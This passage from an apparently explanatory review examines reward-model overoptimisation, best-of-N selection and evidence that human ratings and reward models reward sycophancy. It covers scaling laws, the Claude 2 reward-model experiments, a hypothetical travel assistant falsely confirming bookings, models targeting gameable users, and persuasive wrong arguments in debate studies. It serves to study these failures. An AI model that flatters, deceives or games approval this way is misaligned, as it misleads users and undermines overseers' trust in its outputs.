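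These figures assume a separate threshold for each prompt. If the developer instead pools replies from many users and keeps the top sixteenth overall, the total divergence is still 2.77 nats. Part of it comes from the shift towards highly rated conversations, so the replies to any given prompt change less than the total suggests. Williams and colleagues selected across conversations in this way, but the formula is only a rough guide to their experiments because their main training method, KTO, does not exactly reproduce the selected replies.

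### The 2022 scaling laws

The calculations so far show how selection changes the replies, but developers also want to know when more selection starts to make them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this, using models from the GPT-3 family.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed so many measurements that human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies by marking the reply it scored higher in each pair. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's replies against a proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and checked how the gold model scored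 the results.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 drafts, or a KL divergence of about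 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues tentatively interpret the constants. The proxy's scores are partly noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for favourable noise. If the noise has the same variance as true quality and both follow normal distributions, only half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of noise, which they associate with $\alpha$, slows the gains but never reverses them. They attribute the eventual fall mostly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores become unreliable, and associate this with $\beta$. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

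Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N before it reached the same stage of improvement or decline. Training can raise the divergence by changing a model's wording in ways that don't affect the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with very little divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement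 learning reached a higher peak. So if the two methods produce different amounts of manipulation at 5 nats, that alone does not show that one is inherently more manipulative.

Their analysis also suggests why retraining the reward model might help. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a new proxy at each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a final gold score that is higher by $\beta d \log k$. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

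The experiment leaves out the possibility that the people giving the scores are misled, which is central to manipulation. It treats the gold model's scores as the truth and measures only how far the proxy departs from them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labellers may choose a reply that merely appears to do what they want. If the traveller in the booking example supplied the gold scores, those scores would rise as the system falsely confirmed more bookings, and the results would show no sign of overoptimisation.

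Later work found a similar pattern in training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well, so the difference between the two formulas may not mean much.

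### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models to find out how much the proxy's training data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies to each.

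They start from a simple model in which the true qualities of different replies are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy is $K$ nats from a base policy that knows nothing about quality, its average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The best choice of $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-16, the limit is $1.92\sigma$, and choosing by true quality would gain $1.77\sigma$ on average, so there is little room for any other method to do better at the same divergence.

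The training data imposes a second limit on the gain. In this model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, and the labels carry no information about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, however many drafts the system draws. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 40%.

In the experiments, the highest gold score that each proxy achieved grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. This held for both best-of-N and the exponential weighting that represents ideal reinforcement learning. The evidence clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ less well, especially for the smallest proxy, where the two fits were almost identical.

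Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Best-of-N's divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, so $N$ can grow at most about in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their lower bound guarantees less, so a more cautious developer would let $N$ grow only with the square root of that number. In either case, a developer who doubles $N$ without collecting more feedback may be relying on distinctions that the reward model had too little data to learn.

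Tasks with checkable answers let researchers measure the fall in quality without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a general-purpose reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to reasoning questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. On the harder MATH-500, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. The drop was largest on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Even with the same reward model, then, a value of $N$ that is safe for one kind of question may not be safe for another. Wrong answers to mathematics problems aren't manipulative, but like manipulative answers, they can be selected because the reward model scores them too highly.

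In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, as $N$ grows, the true quality of best-of-N's output changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If this held generally, a developer who saw quality rise and then begin to fall could be confident that it would keep falling.

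But the theorem as stated is too broad, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that replies are good if they score between the 85th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. A single draft is good 10% of the time. Best-of-10 raises this to 40%, best-of-100 lowers it to 1.6%, and best-of-100,000 raises it to nearly 100%, so average quality changes direction twice as $N$ grows. The conclusion does hold when a reply's quality changes direction at most once as its score rises, which may be common. It could fail for manipulation if, for instance, flattery scores well, careful honesty scores better, and an unusually effective deception scores best of all. Manipulation would then rise, fall, and rise again at values of $N$ beyond those the developer tested.

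A reward model can also be accurate on average and still fail under strong selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two typical replies is better. The paper proves that if this error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ achieves the best possible win rate, the chance that its output is truly better than a single random draft. It also confirms that quality can collapse when $N$ is too large.

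The case in which manipulative replies always score highest shows how both results can be true. Suppose that these replies make up 1% of the total and are actually the worst, and that the reward model ranks everything else perfectly. It then misjudges only the pairs that contain one manipulative reply and one other, which are 2% of all pairs. Its 98% accuracy would be excellent by the usual standards. The true win rate rises from 50% for a single draft to about 82% at $N = 10$. It is still 80% at $N = 16$, but at $N = 256$ it is about 8%, far worse than not selecting at all. A developer who relied on the reward model's own judgement at $N = 256$ would see a win rate of 99.6%.

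## Do people's ratings reward manipulative answers?

Selection amplifies whatever preferences the reward model has learned, so the risk of manipulative outputs depends on what people approve of. Most of the evidence on this concerns sycophancy, because researchers can often judge it from the text of a conversation. There is much less evidence on outright deception.

### What annotators chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the better of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, friendlier, or closer to the user's beliefs. For each feature, $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if reply A has more of it, $-1$ if reply B does, and 0 if neither does. They then fitted a logistic regression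 to the crowdworkers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the total into a probability. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

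No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. All else equal, the more agreeable reply therefore won at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.24 in the reward model's score. Selecting from more drafts amplifies a lead of that size fairly slowly. Suppose half the drafts agree with a mistaken user, agreement adds 0.24 to the score, and other differences between drafts add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then outputs an agreeing reply about 60% of the time, and best-of-256 about two-thirds of the time. If the drafts were otherwise more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.25, best-of-16 would reach about 85%.

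Sharma and colleagues also tested this preference directly, with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the candidate replies either agreed with the user or corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections were single lines such as "I don't think that's right", so part of that result may come from a preference for detail. The sycophantic reply usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, though it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

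Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic replies with the full explanations, five people to each pair. They tended to choose the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, though some may have shared them, and they were told not to look anything up. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had told a model to deceive people subtly, drawn 4,096 drafts for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people can recognise a well-argued falsehood outside their expertise than of whether they like flattery. The first question is more relevant to deception, and people usually seem able to recognise such falsehoods, but not when the subject is hard.

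### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A general preference for agreement is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to label the validity of each user claim and to rate each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

They applied this to 41,783 examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset mentioned earlier, crowdworkers played the user. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users of a public website. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. The table gives the agreeability gap, which is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

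| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many comparisons were ties. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Both figures are close to the 56% from the regression, although neither controls for the replies' other qualities. The two replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so people may have chosen the more agreeable one because it was better written.

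The gap was often largest where agreement was warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. Chatbot Arena, the dataset in which real users judged the replies, fits this conclusion less well. Its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel.

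The most useful figures on selection cover only inappropriate agreement. A vote between two replies is a form of best-of-2 judged by a person. Compared with choosing at random, the votes in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point, and the votes in Community Alignment barely changed it.

That increase is small partly because in at least 80% of comparisons, both replies agreed inappropriately or neither did. When exactly one did, people chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A system that draws 16 drafts will more often have both kinds of reply to choose from, so the one-point increase probably understates how much stronger selection could increase inappropriate agreement, given the same preferences.

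People also disliked being wrongly contradicted. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was 4.1 points less likely to challenge a valid claim, about twice the margin for inappropriate agreement. A reward model trained on these votes could reasonably learn to favour some agreement, but it could then also favour agreeing with users who are wrong.

The details warrant caution. Two other language models used as graders showed only fair to moderate agreement with the first on which reply was more agreeable, though all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Three of the paper's authors also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. The researchers did not train a model on these preferences, and their only training experiment used an automated judge instead.

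### Would users choose a more sycophantic chatbot?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured two approval signals besides votes between two replies, namely ratings and willingness to come back. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included investing money and sharing it with other people. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one prompted to be more sycophantic.

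The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that did not, and the extra prompting increased this gap to 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker ($p < 0.10$). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the amount of flattery that people like best, so they do not conclude that people dislike it.

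If that is right, approval rises with sycophancy up to some point and then falls. Selection on approval would make a blunt model more flattering, but would favor less flattering answers once the flattery became excessive. This is reassuring about extreme sycophancy, but less so about subtle manipulation. The prompt made the chatbot more agreeable in all thirty tasks, and participants may have noticed. Best-of-N can instead pick, from sixteen drafts, the one whose flattery a particular user is least likely to notice.

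Participants may also have liked the ordinary chatbot because it helped them. Although it favoured their leanings, it moved their choices away from those leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and it improved accuracy in tasks with correct answers. Sycophantic replies can evidently still contain enough information to help the user. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

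These decisions were mostly economic, and people may want something different when they ask about a quarrel with a friend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which users could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about relationships. That result fits the large gap for moral claims in Chatbot Arena.

### How raters' bias becomes reward bias

A bias in people's choices affects selection only if the reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, they consider every pair of replies where one, $y_1$, agrees with the user and the other, $y_0$, corrects the user. $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply.

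Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward $\hat r$ reproduces these probabilities when

$$\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_0) = \log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}.$$

Averaging both sides over all such pairs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r(y_1)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r(y_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

The right-hand side, $B$, measures the raters' bias. By Theorem 4, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when $B$ is positive. In that case, weak optimisation pressure increases sycophancy. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model, and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

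$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because it averages log-odds. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing replies are subtle and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the rest are blatant and win only 5% of the time. Agreement wins 53% of pairs overall, but $B$ is about $-0.09$ because the log-odds of a 5% win rate are so far below zero. The learned reward is therefore higher for corrections on average.

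This would give little protection under best-of-N. Suppose half the drafts correct the user and score 0, while subtle agreeing replies score 0.62 and blatant ones score $-2.94$. A subtle reply then wins whenever the system draws one. Best-of-2 raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 65%, and best-of-16 raises it to almost 100%. Under the exponential weight, agreement becomes rarer only while $\beta$ is below about 0.1. A developer who checked only the average reward would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy, when it discouraged only blatant sycophancy.

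Real preferences will not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for this. Suppose the raters' probabilities and the reward model's both stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and differ by $\varepsilon$ on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r(y_1)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r(y_0)] \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If raters preferred the agreeing reply 56% of the time in every pair, $B$ would be 0.24. With $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees that the reward model learns the bias only if the model's average error is below about 2.2 percentage points. If the error is larger, the model may not learn the bias. A weak bias can therefore disappear in training, but a strong one is likely to survive.

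Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is. The evidence so far is mixed. The gap for invalid moral claims is much larger among Chatbot Arena's real users than among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, but the overall gap is slightly larger among the crowdworkers. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

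### What an average can hide

The overall gaps combine results from users who want very different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also labelled how open each user seemed to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, when users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the less agreeable reply won slightly more often (a gap of −3.5 points). When users made unverifiable claims about their own experience, the gap was +5.3 points for those who seemed open to criticism and +17.2 points for those who wanted validation or were defensive.

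The gap also varied with the stakes of the claim. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Community Alignment's overall gap was only 1.5 points, but its American annotators favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and the less agreeable one by 14.2 points on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Each of these last two figures is based on only a few hundred comparisons.

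Reward models show a similar split between prompts. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Corrective replies scored higher on most of the others, but that doesn't help users whose questions fall in the 30–40%.

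The same is true of individual people. Suppose 2% of users choose a manipulative reply over an honest one 95% of the time, and everyone else is indifferent. The manipulative reply then wins 50.9% of all comparisons, and a developer would need about 24,000 comparisons to detect the difference reliably. If the developer knew which users were in the 2%, about a dozen comparisons from them would be enough. A reward model that reads the conversation could still identify these users, and in simulations by Williams and colleagues, trained models learned to target gameable users even when they made up only 2% of the total.

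### Approval before the consequences

Crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena voters rate a reply when they read it, before they could have acted on it. This matters more for deception than for flattery, because users can't penalize a lie they haven't yet discovered. None of these studies compares early and late ratings of the same reply, so this argument about timing is untested.

In the booking example, the traveller rates the false confirmation 9 on reading it and the admission of failure 2. Suppose that discovering the missing ticket lowers the 9 to a 1. If a fraction $d$ of travellers discover it before they rate, the false confirmation averages $9 - 8d$, which beats the admission until seven-eighths of them know the truth. Collecting ratings a day or two later might therefore not change which answer scores higher, because people dislike bad news even when it is accurate.

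Collecting ratings later can also raise the honest reply's score. A traveller who learned of the failure at once could book another flight, and might later rate the admission 6. The false confirmation would then have a lower average rating than the admission once three-eighths of travellers had discovered the problem. Cursor's measure of whether code stays in a project has some of the advantage of a later rating, because a programmer may find the fault and remove the code.

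Fewer people will give late ratings, and by then other events may have affected how the user feels about the advice. Many falsehoods also have no consequences that the user would notice. Someone who leaves a conversation still believing that all cells have a nucleus, one of the hardest misconceptions in the 2023 experiment, may be just as satisfied a year later. In such cases, only a rater who can check the facts would mark the reply down.

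## What happens when a reward model picks the answer at inference time?

People mildly prefer answers that agree with them. That preference could disappear when a reward model learns from their choices, or it could grow when the model selects among drafts. Sharma and colleagues tested this by running best-of-N with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, and they also tracked sycophancy through the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The reward model had learned helpfulness from human comparisons, including those in hh-rlhf, and harmlessness from AI judgements.

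### Selecting with Claude 2's reward model

For best-of-N, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. They then had the reward model choose the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 32. Best-of-32 moves the output at most 2.5 nats from the base policy, so the optimization pressure was moderate.

They measured sycophancy in three ways. In the test for feedback sycophancy, a user asks for comments on an argument that GPT-3.5 wrote with a deliberate logical error. The user says either that he likes or wrote the argument, or that he dislikes or did not write it. GPT-4 then judges whether the comments are more positive than those on the same argument when the user expresses no view. The score is how much more often the comments are judged more positive when the user favours the argument than when he does not.

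For answer sycophancy, the user asks a factual question and tentatively offers an opinion, such as a wrong answer or a doubt about the right one. The researchers measured how much accuracy changed compared with asking the same question neutrally. For mimicry sycophancy, the user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but credits it to the wrong poet. They counted the replies that repeated the wrong name without mentioning the right one.

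Sharma and colleagues report that best-of-N lowered answer and mimicry sycophancy, but they do not report a fall in the third form, feedback sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose. The pattern was different again during the training of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant, which used a different reward model.

| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N, Claude 2 reward model | Training of Claude 2 | Training of the older assistant |
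|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | no fall reported | rose | rose |
| Answer | fell | no rise reported | rose |
| Mimicry | fell | rose | no clear trend |

One plausible reason for the difference between tasks is that factual questions have right answers, while feedback on a poem is a judgement of its author's work. The reward model favours truthful replies as well as agreeable ones, so on a factual question an accurate draft can outscore an agreeable one. Comments on an argument can be warm or cool without being plainly false, so the preference for truth does less to offset the preference for agreement. Human choices are consistent with this explanation. In HH-RLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an agreeability gap of +8.6 points for unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work.

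A reward model that lowers sycophancy may still be biased, because a different scorer might have lowered it further. Sharma and colleagues built such a scorer from the same network. Before scoring each reply, they added an opening exchange in which the user asks for accurate, objective answers that ignore the user's opinions, and the assistant agrees. The model that wrote the drafts never saw this exchange. The unmodified reward model consistently selected more sycophantic replies than the prompted one. Both scorers have the same weights, so the network could evidently distinguish some of the less sycophantic drafts, but it gave them lower scores without the added exchange.

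### Why the two methods cannot be compared directly

The two methods differed in more than the optimiser, so the results in the table can't show that reinforcement learning causes mimicry or that selection cures it.

Best-of-N sampled from the helpful-only Claude 1.3, while the training run started from an early version of Claude 2 that was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues attribute that sycophancy partly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

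The two methods also optimised on different prompts. Best-of-N selected among replies to the test questions themselves, so it could pick a draft that named the right poet. Reinforcement learning used Anthropic's general mix of training prompts, so any change on the poetry test had to carry over from those. If training mostly rewarded going along with users whose premises were sound, the model might have learned to accept premises in general, a side effect that selecting among drafts for a single prompt does not have.

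The comparison also did not match the optimization pressure of best-of-N selection to that of training. Best-of-32 can diverge from the base policy by at most 2.5 nats of KL, but Sharma and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the training runs. Even equal KL divergence would not have made the comparison fair, for the reasons Gao and colleagues gave in 2022. A better test would apply both methods to the same base policy and prompts, then compare the results at equal reward.

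Sharma and colleagues also argue that if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, and it did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a penalty changes the model only when it applies. If few training prompts came from users who were mistaken, even a large penalty would have had little effect.

### Selecting from a model told to deceive

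The second experiment applied much stronger selection pressure to a much worse base policy. Sharma and colleagues again used their 266 misconceptions and the helpful-only Claude 1.3, instructed to deceive. A scorer chose one of 4,096 replies to each misconception, and Claude 2 judged whether the chosen reply clearly refuted the misconception. The researchers counted replies that did as truthful and the rest as sycophantic.

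They compared three scorers: the Claude 2 reward model, the same model with an added request for factual accuracy, and an "oracle" that always chose a truthful reply if there was one. All three reduced sycophancy, the prompted model somewhat more than the plain one and the oracle much more. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies that the Claude 2 reward model chose from 4,096 drafts were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the oracle.

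The oracle returns a sycophantic reply only when every draft is sycophantic. This happened for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, where none of the 4,096 drafts clearly refuted the claim, so no scorer could have done better. For the other three-quarters, at least one draft was truthful, but the Claude 2 reward model gave its highest score to a sycophantic draft in about two-thirds of these cases.

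A reward model can score corrections highly and still leave most selected replies sycophantic. Suppose that 1% of drafts correct the user, the rest are sycophantic, and the corrections are spread evenly through the top-scoring tenth. As with the manipulative replies considered earlier, best-of-256 raises the share of corrections from 1% to 10%. Sycophancy therefore falls from 99% to 90%, and a larger $N$ will not reduce it further. An oracle that selected a correction whenever one was available would do so in 92% of batches of 256, leaving only 8% of replies sycophantic. A developer who saw only the first result might correctly report that selection had reduced sycophancy, but would not see how much further it could have fallen.

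Some of the gap between the two scorers may arise because rare drafts are hard to find. Suppose that one draft in 4,096 corrects the user and the rest are sycophantic, that scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that a correction scores 3.6 higher on average. The reward model would then rank the correction above a randomly chosen sycophantic draft more than 99% of the time. But the best of the 4,095 sycophantic drafts would also score about 3.6 above their average, so a sycophantic draft would still win about half the time. The 50-point gap therefore doesn't mean that the reward model scores sycophancy higher in half of all comparisons, and accuracy on pairs of replies is again a poor guide to selection from thousands.

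The exact percentages are uncertain. The hardest group contains only 33 misconceptions, so each figure has a standard error of seven or eight percentage points. Some of the 33 are debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and the researchers concede that a few of the misconceptions may be true. The grading was also strict, counting a reply as sycophantic if it raised doubts about the claim without clearly refuting it.

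The base policy is also unusual, because it writes a truthful draft only when it fails to follow its instructions. Such a draft may be awkwardly written and deserve a low score for that reason. An ordinary assistant would correct many of these misconceptions in its first few drafts. The experiment is more relevant to a model that has already learned to mislead, perhaps through earlier rounds of training on approval. On difficult subjects, the reward model filtered out only a minority of the falsehoods, fewer than an operator of such a model might hope.

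### Prompts that reward agreement and prompts that reward correction

Average sycophancy across many prompts can fall even as it rises on some of them. Shapira and colleagues tested for this by sorting prompts into groups by reward gap (the average score of agreeing replies minus that of corrective ones) and applying best-of-N to each group.

They used two instructions to produce the 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each prompt mentioned earlier. One told the model to support whatever the user believed and never admit that it could be wrong. The other told it to make factual accuracy the top priority. Two models wrote the replies, and most of the questions came from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two sets of factual questions.

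Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. They scored agreement higher than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one. Results were similar across the three sizes. If agreement had no effect on the scores, it would score higher on about half of the prompts by chance, so these models favoured correction overall. Companies that run large chatbots often use much bigger reward models, which may behave differently.

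The 30–40% figure is approximate. It counts every positive gap, however small, and with 64 replies of each kind, chance alone moves the gap by about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores. The two instructions may also have led to replies in different styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might have scored an encouraging tone highly whatever the reply said, and they did not control for length or sentiment.

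Some of the prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. One asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and it is hard to see what a correction would be. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and that template accounts for 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts listed. If the calculation included those prompts, a positive gap on them is not evidence of rewarding error.

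For the selection test, Shapira and colleagues used a different base policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with supervised fine-tuning only. It wrote drafts without any instruction to agree or correct, and one of the reward models chose among them. As $N$ grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the gap had favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it had favoured correction.

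A reward model that scores agreement highly would not necessarily have selected agreement here, because the sorting and the selection used replies from different models. The gap had to carry over from replies written to order to replies written normally. If the researchers had sorted the prompts by the same drafts they then selected from, random variation in the scores would have produced part of the result automatically. The average gap and the highest scores can also point in opposite directions, as in the constructed cases described earlier, but evidently this did not happen often enough to reverse the trend in either group.

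Shapira and colleagues report the direction of each group's trend, but not how often the gap predicted the direction on a single prompt. Many prompts could have moved against the prediction without reversing their group's average. A developer could therefore use the gap to find kinds of questions on which selection is risky, but should not assume that it will classify each question correctly.

These results help explain why answer sycophancy fell in the Claude experiment, which used questions of the same kind. Suppose half of a base policy's replies are sycophantic. Selection raises the share to 70% on the 35% of prompts where the reward model scores agreement higher, and lowers it to 30% on the rest. The overall rate falls from 50% to 44%, even though users would read more sycophantic answers on more than a third of prompts. Sharma and colleagues did not divide their prompts this way, so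 whether this happened with Claude is unknown.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a PPO-trained version of the same Llama model was more sycophantic than the version without PPO. That result is weak evidence about how selection compares with training, because they took both models from public releases and do not say that the PPO run used the reward model that chose the drafts. The drift that the gap predicted came from best-of-N, and the PPO result is only a separate observation that points in a similar direction.

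### Choosing the most persuasive argument

The selection described so far mainly changes which position a reply takes, but selection can also keep the position fixed and find a more convincing argument for it, which is closer to manipulation than simple agreement is. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects a listener who cannot check the facts.

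Their judges answered difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In what the researchers call consultancy, a single adviser who had read the story argued for one answer over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know when. In a debate, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers.

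At each turn the system sampled $N$ arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, estimated which one a judge would find most persuasive. This is best-of-$N$ sampling against predicted approval, and the score does not depend on whether the argument is right.

With one adviser, GPT-4-Turbo judges became less accurate as $N$ grew. Selection helped the advisers who argued for wrong answers more than those who argued for right ones. A judge's accuracy is the average of how often it accepts a correct adviser and how often it rejects a mistaken one, so it can fall even when both advisers improve. If judges accept correct advice 85% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, their accuracy is 62.5%. If selection raises those figures to 88% and 70%, accuracy drops to 59%. (These percentages are illustrative.)

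Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, leaving more room for improvement when they argued for wrong ones. Selection may also have found deceptive arguments that the models rarely produced in a single attempt. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If the first is right, the damage should level off once the wrong arguments are about as good as the right ones, but if rare deceptive arguments are responsible, it could keep growing with $N$.

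With two opponents, the relationship reversed, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements because the advantage of arguing for the correct answer increased with skill. The table shows judges' accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments using best-of-16 sampling.

| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

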